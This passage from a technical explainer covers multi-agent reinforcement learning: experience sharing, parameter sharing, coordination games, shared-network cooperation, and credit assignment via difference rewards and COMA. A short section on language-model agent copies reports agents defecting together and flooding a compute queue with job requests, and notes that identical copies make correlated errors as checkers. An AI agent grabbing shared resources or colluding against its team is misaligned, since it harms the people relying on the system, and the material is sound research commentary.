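If an agent expected a return of 2, received a reward of 10 and expects no further reward, the surprise is 8. The agent compares this with the surprise at each of its last 1,500 steps and sends the new step to the other agents only if it ranks near the top, which means the top 150 for a target of 10%. The receivers add the step to their own replay buffers and otherwise learn as usual.

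The clearest gain was in Pursuit, a game in which several agents must surround a target. After 800,000 training steps, the total reward was 181.4 without sharing and 454.5 with it. Sending 1% to 10% of steps gave the best results, while sending every step, or the same small fraction chosen at random, brought no significant improvement. A Q-learning agent draws the same number of samples at each update however full its buffer is, so routine steps from other agents probably displace more useful ones.

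Gerstgrasser and colleagues also tested Christianos and colleagues' actor-critic algorithm in Pursuit. It needed about 8 million steps to reach a similar level of performance, so its success in the warehouse did not carry over to every task. In one of the other games they tested, a single network for all the agents beat selective sharing, and in another it did equally well.

Selective sharing requires interchangeable agents, with the same actions and the same kinds of observation. Otherwise, a shared step may mean something different to the receiver. Because the sender chooses steps that surprise it, it may also share steps that the receiver already predicts well. Gerstgrasser and colleagues do not expect the rule to work when agents are very different.

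Later work suggests that adding more learners to the pool has diminishing returns. Bapoo and Nyirenda (2026), in *Comparative Study of Multi-Agent Actor-Critic Algorithms in Parameterized Action Reinforcement Learning*, gave three, five or ten agents separate networks and a shared replay buffer. One of the three algorithms they tested improved consistently over its single-agent version, and the other two improved modestly. Using more than five agents required more computation but added little benefit. However, their method merged the agents' choices into a single action, so the agents were closer to a committee than to a group whose members act separately.

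### A swarm of small language models

Language models can share experience as plain text. *Sharing is Caring* (Amico, Andrade and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from the company Gensyn in which models send one another questions together with their attempts at answering them. Each receiver then trains on the attempts as if it had written them itself, however unlikely that would have been. The method therefore omits the importance weight's correction for the sender's policy.

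They trained eight copies of Qwen2.5, each with 0.5 billion parameters, for 2,000 rounds on puzzles in arithmetic, logic and similar subjects. A program checked the answers, usually giving 1 for a correct one and 0 otherwise. The models wrote eight answers to each question, and in every setting each model trained on eight questions per round. Only the mix of its own and other models' questions changed:

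| Own questions per round | Questions from others | Shared by the other seven, before filtering | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 561.79 |
| 6 | 2 | 42 | 854.43 |
| 4 | 4 | 28 | 1093.31 |
| 2 | 6 | 14 | 945.87 |

The total adds up the rewards of all eight models over the whole of training, so it reflects how fast they learned as well as how good they became. It nearly doubled when half the data came from others. When three quarters did, the total was lower, and rewards swung widely as the models learned and then forgot. Amico and colleagues suggest that good models were learning from worse ones' answers, and that the pool deteriorated because every model took a lot from it and contributed little. The pool was also small, with two questions from each model.

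The comparison with no sharing is flawed because only the sharing runs could discard uninformative samples. The training algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average for all eight answers to the same question, so a model learns nothing from a question when all eight are right or all eight are wrong. A model with a 5% chance of answering correctly will get all eight wrong about 66% of the time. Models in the sharing runs removed such questions from the pool before choosing samples, while the baseline trained on everything it produced. Some of the gain may therefore come from filtering, and comparing against a baseline that also discards these questions would measure how much. On the other hand, the models that shared half their data wrote only half as many answers as the baseline.

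Gensyn also ran an open demonstration on thousands of volunteers' machines, where models picked shared samples at random without a filter. The same small Qwen2.5 model still did better in the swarm than alone after about 175 rounds, so filtering is unlikely to explain all of the benefit of sharing. A stronger model, Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, performed about the same either way.

### Agents that decide when to copy

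Language-model agents can also decide for themselves when to learn from others. *From Solo to Social Learning* (Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, 2026) tested whether they do this well. Each agent pursued its own reward, and looking at a peer used tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) that the agent could otherwise have used for searching or acting. The researchers compared populations of these agents with independent learners that used the same number of tokens.

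In the first experiment, ten agents repeatedly chose among 25 options with unknown average payoffs. An agent could look at a peer's latest choice and payoff before choosing. A simple algorithm gained substantially from doing this, so the information was useful. None of the three language models did reliably better with it for the same number of tokens, and GPT-OSS-20B's reward per token fell by about half.

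Individual decisions to copy were mostly good. In 93.2% of comparable cases, the option a GPT-OSS-20B agent copied was better than anything it had found by itself. But the agents concentrated on options they had already seen and tried fewer new ones. Qwen3-14B agents sometimes deliberated so long that they ran out of tokens before choosing. They completed a choice in 81.0% of rounds with peers and 98.1% without. Forcing agents to explore fixed the first problem and reserving tokens for the choice fixed the second, but neither gave the social groups a reliable lead.

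The second experiment used skill files, which are written instructions that an agent follows when solving a task. Groups of five agents could revise their own files or copy a peer's over 49 rounds. When both used the same resources for learning, groups that could copy scored 0.14 percentage points higher than independent learners with GPT-OSS-120B and 0.98 points higher with GLM-5.3-Flash. The standard errors were 0.35 and 0.85, so neither result is a clear gain. Copying let GLM improve sooner and GPT-OSS use about a third fewer learning tokens. Part of that saving came from the design, because a copied file already had a score, while each new revision had to be tested on 100 examples.

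Copying also reduced variety. By the end of a GPT-OSS run, all five agents' files usually descended from a single early revision, whereas independent learners still had almost five separate lines of descent. Jha and colleagues also tested the timing of copying by giving each agent exactly four chances to copy, either all in the first ten rounds or spread over the whole run. With GLM, spreading them out gave peers time to produce something worth copying, and final accuracy was 2.42 points higher than with early copying and 3.00 points higher than with learning alone.

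These results are consistent with those from the warehouse. The warehouse robots received their teammates' steps automatically and could learn from them without giving up any of their own exploration. The agents in the skill-file experiment all trained on the same examples, so copying a file gave them the results of another agent's search but no new training data.

It also matters how a system chooses which lessons to show an agent. In *XferAgent*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) gave agents written lessons from their own and other agents' past tasks. Using the model GPT-5.6 Luna, agents scored 48.17% on 301 test questions with no memory, and lower with each of five existing memory systems. With XferAgent, they scored 52.16%. XferAgent ranks lessons partly by how well agents did on earlier tasks when shown those lessons. Without this ranking, its score dropped to 48.17%, the same as with no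 memory. The difference is only 12 questions, but it fits the results from Pursuit, where sharing without selection also failed to help.

### A procedure for sharing experience

The experiments suggest the following order of work.

1. Check the rewards before sharing anything, because shared experience also speeds up learning from bad ones. If one of the ten robots reports that moving to zone A pays 5, for example, all the robots still in B may rush there at once.

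2. Check that a step means the same thing to the sender and the receiver. Swap two agents in a recorded situation and see whether the same actions lead to the same rewards and next states. If they do not, share only among agents of the same type, or share episodes that each receiver can interpret for itself.

3. Train independent learners first. Sharing has most to offer when rewards are rare and some agents learn much later than others, or not at all. If every agent already learns quickly, expect a saving in time at best.

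4. Start with a small share and vary it. For replay buffers, 1% to 10% of each agent's steps is a reasonable first range. For language models that train on one another's answers, try a quarter and a half before going higher. Include runs with no sharing and with everything shared. If agents copy finished skills, spread the copying over the whole of training.

5. Filter by what the receiver can learn. Drop groups of answers that all got the same reward, prefer surprising steps, and rank written lessons by the results that followed their use. A surprising step may just be a matter of chance, so compare the filter with a random selection of the same size. Give the independent learners the same filter wherever possible, and count every environment step and token that each group uses.

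6. Watch individual agents and the variety of their behaviour as well as the average reward. Reduce the share if rewards start to swing, if the best agents get worse while the weakest improve, or if agents run out of budget before they act. A falling number of distinct strategies is an early warning that nobody is exploring. If the algorithm uses importance weights, a few very large ones mean that the agents' policies have drifted too far apart for the shared data to be reliable.

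7. Measure *G* again after training with sharing switched off. If the agents then do no better than independent learners that cost the same, the sharing has not paid for itself. Check the lessons for cheating too.

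## Deciding how much of the policy the agents share

Parameter sharing goes further than sharing experience, because the agents use a single network. This saves data and memory but also makes the agents more alike, which helps when they should all do the same thing and hurts when they should not.

### One network for many agents

With full sharing, the training algorithm pools everyone's steps before it changes the network's weights θ. If *n* agents each contribute *m* steps, the policy gradient becomes

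$$\frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{m} u_{i,t}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a_{i,t}\mid o_{i,t};\theta)$$

If each of *n* agents collects *m* steps, a shared network averages its gradient over *nm* steps, while a separate network for each agent averages over only *m*. If the agents are interchangeable and their steps are independent, pooling cuts the noise in the gradient by a factor of √*n*, so with ten agents the noise falls to about a third. The actual reduction is smaller because the experiences of agents in the same episode are correlated.

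In *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates*, Le and Ta (2026) point out that one agent's bad update to a shared network harms every agent that uses it, whereas with separate networks it affects only that agent's own policy. They tested this in StarCraft battles with an algorithm that updates the agents one after another. When the agents shared a network, training became unstable, and in one battle some runs never converged. Limiting how far the earlier agents' updates could amplify the later ones made training much steadier.

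To tell the agents apart, designers usually add an index to the input, which is a list of zeros with a single 1 in the agent's own position. In the network's first layer, this has a simple effect:

$$W\begin{pmatrix} o \\ e_i \end{pmatrix} = W_o\,o + w_i$$

Here $e_i$ is the index and $w_i$ is the column of weights it selects. Each agent therefore gets its own offset and shares all the other weights. With ten agents and 64 units in the first layer, the index adds only 640 weights, but later layers can turn these offsets into very different behaviour.

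In principle, a single shared policy can reproduce any set of separate policies if it receives each agent's index as input. *Single or Multiple Policies for Phase-Structured Reinforcement Learning?* (Loussouarn, Nayak and Leung, 2026) proves this for a related case, in which one agent's task passes through known phases. A policy that receives the phase as input can follow policy *m* in phase *m*, so it can reproduce any set of separate policies. The same argument works with agents in place of phases.

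If separate networks still do better, the reason must be a limit on learning, such as network size, finite data or training that may stop at a poor solution. In Loussouarn and colleagues' experiments, separate policies benefited from long phases, large differences between phases and plenty of data for each one. With a total budget of *B* steps and *M* phases, each separate policy gets only about *B*/*M* steps. Phases are an imperfect analogy for agents, because phases follow one another while agents act at the same time and affect each other's results.

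### When agents must choose different actions

Agents with identical policies can fail at tasks that require them to act differently. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1, and both get a reward of 1 if their choices differ and nothing if they match. Two robots at a narrow doorway face the same problem, because one has to go first while the other waits.

Suppose the agents share a policy, have no index and observe the same thing. Each then chooses 0 with the same probability α, independently of the other. As Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show, the probability of success is

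$$\alpha(1-\alpha) + (1-\alpha)\alpha = 2\alpha(1-\alpha) = \tfrac12 - 2\left(\alpha-\tfrac12\right)^2$$

The squared term cannot be negative, so the agents succeed at most half the time, however long they train. With separate policies, they can succeed every time if one always chooses 0 and the other always chooses 1.

The proof depends on the agents having identical inputs and choosing independently. Giving each agent an index removes the limit, because one network can then learn that agent 1 chooses 0 and agent 2 chooses 1. A coin toss that both agents see does not help, because whichever way it lands, both still choose 0 with the same probability. They need random signals that are linked but different, such as a red card dealt to one and a black card to the other.

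The limit also applies only when the agents choose once. If the game repeats and the agents remember the last round, they can share the rule "choose at random until our choices differ, then repeat them". On average they fail once before their choices differ, and they never fail after that. Another solution is to let one agent see the other's choice before making its own. Fu and colleagues use such policies, which require the agents to communicate while they act.

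### How the loss grows with the group

In a larger group, the loss can be enormous. Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, consider an even number *n* of agents that each choose 0 or 1. The group gets a reward of 1 only if the first half of the agents all choose 0 and the second half all choose 1, or the other way round. With a shared policy and no index, the best possible result as a share of the optimum is

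$$\frac{J_{\text{share}}}{J^*} = \max_\alpha\; 2\,\alpha^{n/2}(1-\alpha)^{n/2} = \frac{2}{2^n}$$

The maximum is at α = ½, which gives the same limit of one half for two agents but 2/1,024, or about 0.2%, for ten.

This game is unusually strict because only two of the 1,024 joint choices earn a reward. If any even split counted, ten identical agents tossing coins would succeed about 25% of the time (252 of the joint choices).

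The loss is smaller still when a near miss is almost as good as the best split, as with the ten robots and two zones. If every robot chooses zone A with probability *p*, the expected total is

$$25 + 65p - 90p^2$$

This peaks at about 36.7 when *p* is 0.36, compared with 39 for the best split, so identical policies would leave that group only about 6% below the best result. An index matters most when the agents have to divide the work exactly.

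### Several equally good solutions

The different-actions game has two perfect solutions, and separate learners have to settle on the same one. Let *p* and *q* be the probabilities that agents 1 and 2 choose 0. The probability of success is *p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*, and its slope with respect to *p* is 1 − 2*q*. If agent 2 chooses 0 even slightly more than half the time, training pushes agent 1 towards 1, which pushes agent 2 further towards 0.

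Fu and colleagues prove that separate policies trained by policy gradient can reach a perfect solution in this way. Their initial weights determine which one they reach. Both slopes are zero when *p* and *q* are exactly ½, but random variation soon moves the policies away from that point. A shared policy without an index stays there because ½ is the best value it can have.

Since both solutions are equally good, agents from different training runs may not work together. If half of all runs end in each solution, agent 1 from one run and agent 2 from another will make the same choice half the time.

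Separate networks do not solve the problem for every algorithm. Value decomposition methods learn action values for each agent, and each agent picks the action with the highest estimate. Fu and colleagues prove that these methods cannot represent the different-actions game, with or without shared weights. If agent 1's estimate is higher for action 0, the method cannot also rate the solution in which agent 1 chooses action 1 as best. If each agent's estimates are equal for both actions, all four joint choices look equally good, including the two that earn nothing.

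The effect also appears outside toy games. Fu and colleagues improved a strong policy-gradient method in many StarCraft and simulated football scenarios by giving the agents individual or agent-specific policies.

### When agents should do the same thing

Agents with separate policies can also lower their shared reward by updating at the same time, even when each update would raise it alone. In an example from Kuba and colleagues, two agents each draw a number from a bell curve, and both receive the product as their reward. Each agent learns only the mean of its curve. If the means are −0.25 and 0.25, the expected reward is −0.0625. Agent 1 can improve it by raising its mean, and agent 2 by lowering its own. But if both move by 1, the largest step allowed in the example, the means become 0.75 and −0.75 and the expected reward falls to −0.5625.

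Kuba and colleagues avoid this by updating the agents in turn. Once agent 1 has moved up to 0.75, agent 2 gains by moving up to 1.25, which raises the expected reward to about 0.94. A shared policy avoids the conflict altogether, because the expected reward with a common mean μ is μ², which is never negative.

Traffic conventions are a more familiar case in which everyone benefits from making the same choice. In 2008, Ellowitz simulated one in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning and Genetic Policy Sharing*, using up to 50 round robots in a closed arena. Each robot had four touch sensors and earned more reward the further it travelled. At each decision it could drive straight or turn to a new heading, and it learned its own table of action values. When robots touched, one could send its policy to the other, which adopted the policy if it was better than its own.

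Among robots that never shared policies, some preferred to turn left after a collision and others right, so they kept getting in each other's way. When robots shared policies, they all settled on the same preference and travelled faster, especially in crowded arenas. Frequent sharing made them settle sooner, but even occasional sharing raised their final speed. Sharing policies did not improve the final performance of Tan's hunters, but those hunters could catch their prey alone and had less to gain from a common convention.

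### A prisoner's dilemma with 900 agents

Sharing a network can also affect whether agents with conflicting interests cooperate. Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, placed 900 agents on a 30 by 30 grid with joined edges. At every step, each agent either cooperated or defected in a Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbours, and its reward was its average payoff:

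| | Neighbour cooperates | Neighbour defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 1 | −*D* |
| Agent defects | 1 + *D* | 0 |

A larger *D* makes the dilemma harsher, and Weng and Lee varied it from 0.1 to 0.4. All the agents used one network, which estimated the value of each action from the last moves of the agent and its neighbours. The agents usually chose the action with the higher value, but a parameter called the temperature controlled how random their choices were. Weng and Lee lowered it gradually over 95,000 training steps, then stopped the learning and measured cooperation over another 5,000 steps, with 30 random seeds for each setting.

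Cooperation was high when the agents had explored little, and it fell steadily as exploration increased. The same happened with 2,500 agents and with different network sizes, memory sizes and training algorithms. Weng and Lee also found that the largest *D* at which more than 55% of choices were still cooperative fell steadily as exploration rose.

They then divided the agents at random into ten groups of 90, each with its own network. The limit on *D* again fell at first, but at high exploration it levelled off and partly recovered. However, they had to measure this limit at 15% cooperation instead of 55%, because the grouped agents cooperated much less to begin with. Using ten networks made cooperation less sensitive to exploration, but there is no evidence that it produced more cooperation. If the group objective is total cooperation, one network with little exploration may be the better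 choice.

Falling below the 55% mark can mean that the network has become almost indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Choices in the test were still slightly random, with a temperature of 0.10, so an agent cooperates 55% of the time if its estimated value of cooperating is only 0.02 above that of defecting. Weng and Lee did find that the two values moved closer together as exploration rose.

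### Do incentives explain the collapse?

Weng and Lee argue that incentives alone cannot explain the fall in cooperation, because it happened even when the payoffs stayed the same. They attribute it to the shared network, which has to combine conflicting experience from agents in different situations.

But defecting pays more in every single round. If *k* of an agent's four neighbours cooperate, the gain from defecting is

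$$\frac{k(1+D)}{4} - \frac{k-(4-k)D}{4} = D$$

An agent can gain from cooperating only if doing so makes its neighbours cooperate more in later rounds. Each extra cooperating neighbour adds (1 + *D*)/4 to the agent's payoff per round. If we ignore the small effect of discounting, each cooperative move must therefore lead to more than 4*D*/(1 + *D*) extra cooperative moves from neighbours, which is 0.8 moves when *D* = 0.25.

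Exploration weakens this response. Neighbours that act almost at random do not reciprocate cooperation, so defecting is the best choice against them. The incentive to cooperate therefore varied in these experiments even though the payoffs were fixed. Once everyone has learned to defect, reducing exploration may not restore cooperation, because defecting is also the best reply to neighbours that always defect. In the Stag Hunt, partners that act at random similarly lead hunters to favour hares.

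Weng and Lee's best evidence for their explanation comes from adding both the current temperature and the stage of training to the network's input. With this change, cooperation stayed roughly steady as exploration rose. The payoffs were the same, so the missing information clearly mattered. However, a network that can distinguish early noise from later behaviour can also learn when cooperation is likely to be reciprocated, so this result fits both explanations.

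A more direct test would freeze a trained group and train one new agent against it with a separate network. If the new agent got the most reward by defecting, incentives would be enough to explain why defection persists. Designers could also reward cooperation more than defection in every round and see whether the shared network still fails. Weng and Lee tried neither, so their results are much stronger evidence that the collapse happens than of what causes it.

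### Shared and dedicated policies compared

Other recent comparisons suggest that the right amount of sharing depends on how similar the agents' jobs are. *Prism* (Kim, Oh and Kim, 2026) tested several arrangements with five random seeds each. One shared network did better than separate ones in foraging and StarCraft tasks, where the agents mostly benefit from behaving alike. Separate networks did better when the agents controlled different parts of a single simulated robot, such as its front and hind legs.

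There are several options in between. Designers can sort agents into groups that each share a network, but methods that form the groups from early training data may sort them badly. They can also give each agent a mask that switches off parts of a common network. *Prism* uses a compact version of this, which splits each weight matrix into three factors:

$$W = U\,\mathrm{diag}(s)\,V^{\top}$$

All the agents share *U* and *V*, but each has its own mask for some of the numbers in *s*. A matrix with 128 rows and 128 columns has 16,384 weights but only 128 numbers in *s*, so the masks need little memory. This method performed about as well as the alternatives or better, whether or not the agents needed similar behaviour.

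The same choice arises with language models that have different roles. In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, Park, Cho and Lee (2026) trained a searcher to find passages in Wikipedia and a generator to answer questions from them. They used adapters, which are small sets of trainable weights added to a frozen model. In one version the two roles shared an adapter, and in the other each role had its own adapter, half the size of the shared one. Each role had different instructions, which identified the role to the shared version much as an index would.

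Dedicated adapters gave better final results than a shared one. Across seven sets of questions, they raised the average share of exactly correct answers from 38.5% to 39.8% with Qwen2.5-7B and from 45.2% to 46.6% with Qwen3-8B. With Qwen3-8B, the shared adapter was slightly ahead early in training, but the dedicated ones overtook it and their lead grew. Park and colleagues suggest that the roles learned from each other at first, then interfered with each other as they specialised.

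These gains are small, and tuning may explain part of them, because Park and colleagues chose separate learning rates for the two Qwen3-8B adapters to keep training stable. The number of trainable weights also seems to matter. A single shared model with all its weights trained scored 42.3% and 47.2%, better than either version with adapters. Park and colleagues did not train two full models for comparison.

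### Copies make the same mistakes

Teams of language-model agents often share all their weights, because every agent runs the same frozen model. The agents differ only in their instructions, their tools and what they have read, so they can behave very similarly. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 such agents started at the same time and had to build a computer game together. Eighteen of them created a branch (a separate line of work in the code repository) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop".

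This is a version of the different-actions game with many more options. If two identical agents each choose name *k* with probability $p_k$, they clash with probability $\sum_k p_k^2$. With 100 equally likely names, that would be 1%. Among the 30 agents, at least 153 of the 435 possible pairs (35%) chose the same name, because the agents strongly preferred one name. Including each agent's number in the name would have prevented the clash.

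Other clashes do more damage. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma run by Anthropic, agents that could communicate all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. In another experiment, agents competing for limited computing capacity sent 2.4 million job requests in one run, and the system accepted only 117. The second experiment is weaker evidence about copies, since selfish agents running different models might also have flooded the queue.

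Copies are also less useful for checking one another's work. Suppose that *n* agents estimate the same quantity and any two of them have errors with correlation ρ. Averaging their answers reduces the random error only as much as averaging this many independent agents would:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With 30 agents and a correlation of 0.2, the team is equivalent to about 4.4 independent agents. Adding more copies cannot raise this above 5. Averaging also does not reduce an error that all the agents make in the same direction.

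Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, because they will have different histories and often run different models. Its examples are observations, not a controlled comparison of identical and mixed teams, but they are still a good reason to measure how often agents fail on the same cases before treating the agents as independent checks.

### Choosing full, grouped or no sharing

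| Arrangement | Where it fits best | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Full sharing with an index | Agents with the same actions, similar jobs and little data each | Agents stay too alike, and one agent's bad updates affect all |
| Grouped sharing | A few clearly different types of agent or job | Poorly chosen groups, with less data for each network |
| No sharing | Very different jobs and plenty of data for each agent | Slow learning, and updates or conventions that clash |

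Sharing the full policy and giving each agent an index is a good starting point for interchangeable agents. Designers can check whether the index works by giving two agents the same observation and counting how often they choose conflicting actions. If the conflicts persist, a stronger signal, such as an assigned job or priority, may be enough. Designers can also reward agents for behaving differently, but this is useful only if the differences improve the group's result.

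A comparison with separate networks, trained on the same total number of steps, is also worthwhile. It should run until both curves level off, because Park and colleagues' shared adapter would have looked better in a short test. If separate networks do better only at the end, designers could train one network first and then give each agent its own copy to train further. This would keep the early saving in data, although the copies might be slow to diverge.

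Groups that share a policy should be based on known differences between agents, such as a robot's body or its job. Random groups, like those in Weng and Lee's experiment, leave each network with less data without matching the network to a particular task. If all the agents need a common convention, such as which way to turn, the groups also have to learn it together or be given it as a rule.

Designers who use a frozen language model may not be able to give each agent separate weights. They can still give each agent its own identifier, assign tasks before work starts, and stagger retries so that copies don't all act at once. For important checks, they can use a different model or a person, provided that the reviewer doesn't tend to miss the same errors as the agents.

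## Rewarding each agent for the difference it makes

Every update needs a number that measures how good an action was, whether agents have separate networks or share one. If that number is the team's total reward, the training algorithm still has to work out how much each agent contributed, which is the credit assignment problem. Poor credit assignment slows learning by making the estimated gradient noisier, according to *Agent-Temporal Credit Assignment for Optimal Policy Preservation in Sparse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

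A shared reward gives every agent the group's total, and a local reward gives each agent only what it collects itself. A difference reward gives each agent the total minus what it would have been without that agent. *Analysing Congestion Problems in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) has the usual formula:

$$D_i(z) = G(z) - G(z_{-i})$$

Here *z* is the state of the whole group and $z_{-i}$ is the same state with agent *i* removed. Agent *i* cannot influence the second term, so whatever it does to raise $D_i$ raises *G* by the same amount. The difference reward is therefore factored, like a shared reward. It is usually more learnable because the subtraction cancels much of the other agents' effect on the reward.

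### The ten robots again

Each robot in zone A collects 10 minus the number of robots there, and each robot in zone B collects 2.5. When each robot's reward was the amount it collected, seven robots went to A and the group collected 28.5 in total. The highest possible total is 39, with four robots in A.

If *n* robots are in A, taking one away changes the total by

$$n(10-n) - (n-1)(11-n) = 11 - 2n$$

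A robot in A collects 10 − *n* points but reduces the reward of each of the other *n* − 1 robots there by one point. A robot in B affects no other robot, so its difference reward is the 2.5 points it collects.

| Robots in A | Reward of a robot in A | Reward of a robot in B | What a robot from B would get in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 2.5 | −1 |
| 7 | −3 | 2.5 | −5 |

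With three robots in A, a fourth gains by joining them. With five, one gains by leaving. Four is the only number at which nobody wants to move, so the only equilibrium in which the robots make definite choices is now the best split. (There is still an equilibrium in which every robot picks A at random about 36% of the time, with an expected total of 36.7, but small differences between the robots push learners away from it.)

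At the best split, the total *G* is 39 but the difference rewards add up to 27, so good rewards need not add up to *G*.

### A hundred robots at ten sites

A shared reward would also make four robots in A an equilibrium, but it has a weakness in larger groups. Suppose there are ten copies of the site with ten robots each, and *G* is the total for all ten sites. Every robot but one picks A with probability 0.4, and the remaining robot tries both zones to find out which is better.

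On average, 3.6 of the other nine robots at its site are in A. Its difference reward in A is 9 − 2 × 3.6 = 1.8 on average, compared with 2.5 in B.

| Reward | Average advantage of A over B | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Own earnings | +2.9 | 1.5 in A, 0 in B |
| Shared | −0.7 | about 11 in either zone |
| Difference | −0.7 | 2.9 in A, 0 in B |

Rewarding the robot for its own earnings clearly favours the wrong zone. The shared reward and the difference reward both favour B by 0.7, but the shared reward also varies with the luck of the 99 other robots, which makes the gap harder to detect. To detect it at two standard errors, the robot would have to try each zone about 1,900 times with the shared reward and about 70 times with the difference reward.

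Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, compare the shared reward to stock options, which give employees a reason to help the company. In a large company, though, employees have a hard time seeing how their work affects the share price. Wolpert and colleagues saw the same problem in their bar experiments, where the shared reward worked well with few agents but got worse as the number grew. The difference reward also needed less information, because an agent had to know only how many others came on its own night, while the shared reward required the attendance on all seven nights.

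### What to compare an action with

Designers cannot always remove an agent. Some simulators have no natural way to make a car vanish from a motorway, and a team may be unable to finish a task with a member missing. Designers can instead replace the agent's action with a default, such as standing still. Any default keeps the reward factored as long as it does not depend on what the agent did, but some defaults leave more noise in the reward than others.

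Wolpert and Tumer show that, under mild approximations, the best term to subtract is the average of *G* over the actions the agent might have taken, with everyone else's actions fixed. They call the resulting reward the aristocrat utility. If the robot at the ten sites also picks A 40% of the time, subtracting this average lowers the noise in its reward for A from 2.9 to 1.8 and raises the noise for B from 0 to 1.2. The advantage of B is still 0.7, but the robot now needs only about 37 tries of each zone.

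The average used in the reward depends on the agent's own policy, so it goes out of date when the agent changes its policy in response to that reward. Wolpert and Tumer avoided this problem by using a fixed default close to the agent's average action. Policy gradients avoid it in a different way.

### The counterfactual baseline

In a StarCraft battle, designers cannot go back to an exact moment and replay it with one soldier doing something else. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, therefore let a critic estimate what would have happened. Their method, COMA, trains a network $Q(s,\mathbf{a})$ to predict the team's return after joint action $\mathbf{a}$ in state *s*. Agent *i*'s policy then learns from the advantage

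$$A_i(s,\mathbf{a}) = Q(s,\mathbf{a}) - \sum_{a'_i} \pi_i(a'_i \mid o_i)\, Q\big(s,(\mathbf{a}_{-i},a'_i)\big)$$

The sum is the counterfactual baseline. It holds the other agents' actions fixed and averages over agent *i*'s alternatives, each weighted by how likely the agent was to choose it.

With a single site again and four of the other nine robots in A, the total is 37.5 if the last robot also picks A and 39 if it picks B. If it picks A with probability 0.4, the baseline is 0.4 × 37.5 + 0.6 × 39 = 38.4. The advantage is therefore −0.9 for picking A and 0.6 for picking B.

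Subtracting the baseline does not change the average update. Call the baseline *b*. It is the same whichever action agent *i* takes, so its average contribution to the policy gradient is

$$\sum_{a_i} \pi_i(a_i)\,\nabla \log \pi_i(a_i)\; b = b \sum_{a_i} \nabla \pi_i(a_i) = b\,\nabla \sum_{a_i} \pi_i(a_i) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

The first step uses the identity π∇log π = ∇π, and the last uses the fact that an agent's probabilities add up to 1 however the weights change. The argument also requires that the other agents do not react to agent *i*'s action within the same time step, which holds when all agents choose at once. The baseline may depend on the current policy, so the circular problem is harmless.

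The robot example shows what the baseline does change. Let *p* be the robot's probability of picking A. The gradient of log π with respect to *p* is 1/*p* when the robot picks A and −1/(1 − *p*) when it picks B.

| | Update after A | Update after B | Average update |
|---|---|---|---|
| No baseline | 37.5 / 0.4 = 93.75 | −39 / 0.6 = −65 | −1.5 |
| With baseline | −0.9 / 0.4 = −2.25 | −0.6 / 0.6 = −1 | −1.5 |

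Without the baseline, each update makes the robot much more likely to choose whichever zone it has just tried, and the useful −1.5 becomes apparent only after many rounds. The baseline makes every update lower the probability of A.

The critic also has to be practical to compute. Five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions, far too many for a network with one output per joint action. COMA's critic instead takes the other agents' actions as input and has one output for each of agent *i*'s own actions, so it needs only ten outputs.

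Foerster and colleagues tested COMA in four StarCraft battles, training 35 times in each. To isolate the effect of the baseline, they also trained agents with the same kind of joint critic but an ordinary baseline, which estimates how good the state is without singling out any agent. The table gives the percentage of battles won:

| Units on each side | Best result with separate critics | Joint critic, ordinary baseline | COMA |
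|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 56 | 83 | 87 |
| 5 marines | 63 | 71 | 81 |
| 5 wraiths | 57 | 76 | 82 |
| 2 dragoons, 3 zealots | 27 | 39 | 47 |

COMA did better in all four battles, but its 95% interval overlaps the ordinary baseline's in every battle except the one with wraiths. In three of the battles, the joint critic accounted for more of the improvement than the counterfactual baseline did.

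### When the critic is wrong

COMA needs accurate estimates even for actions that the agents rarely take, because its baseline includes them. These estimates are harder to get right as the team grows. Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020), in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, tested COMA on two small grid tasks. In one, rovers had to spread out over landmarks, and in the other, predators had to keep a wandering prey in sight. With five or eight predators, COMA did worse than independent learners without credit assignment.

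Castellini and colleagues apply the subtraction to each step's reward instead of the estimated return. When they gave the algorithm the true reward function, it learned good policies at every team size. When it had to learn the reward function from data, it still beat COMA but fell short of the best result in the larger rover teams. They attribute the advantage over COMA to the reward being easier to predict than the return. The reward for a given state and joint action stays the same throughout training, while COMA's critic has to predict the return, which changes whenever the policies do.

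But their method can miss delayed effects. Suppose an agent opens a door, and at the next step the team earns a reward of 10 because the door is open. By then the team gets the 10 whatever the agent does, so the agent's difference reward is zero at both steps and it never learns to open doors. Castellini and colleagues offer a proof that their subtraction leaves the expected gradient unchanged, but they overlook that an agent's action can alter the later states in which the algorithm makes its comparisons. An accurate COMA critic would credit the agent, since it predicts the whole return that follows from opening the door. Wolpert and colleagues' original theory also covers this case, because it removes everything the agent's action affected, including later events, but the designers then have to know which events those are.

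### The Shapley value

Comparing the group with and without one agent can also hide contributions when agents can stand in for each other. Suppose one robot can unlock a storeroom, and either of two others can carry out a crate worth 6. The group loses 6 if the first robot is removed, but nothing if one carrier is removed, because the other can still carry the crate. Each carrier therefore gets a difference reward of zero, although the group needs one of them.

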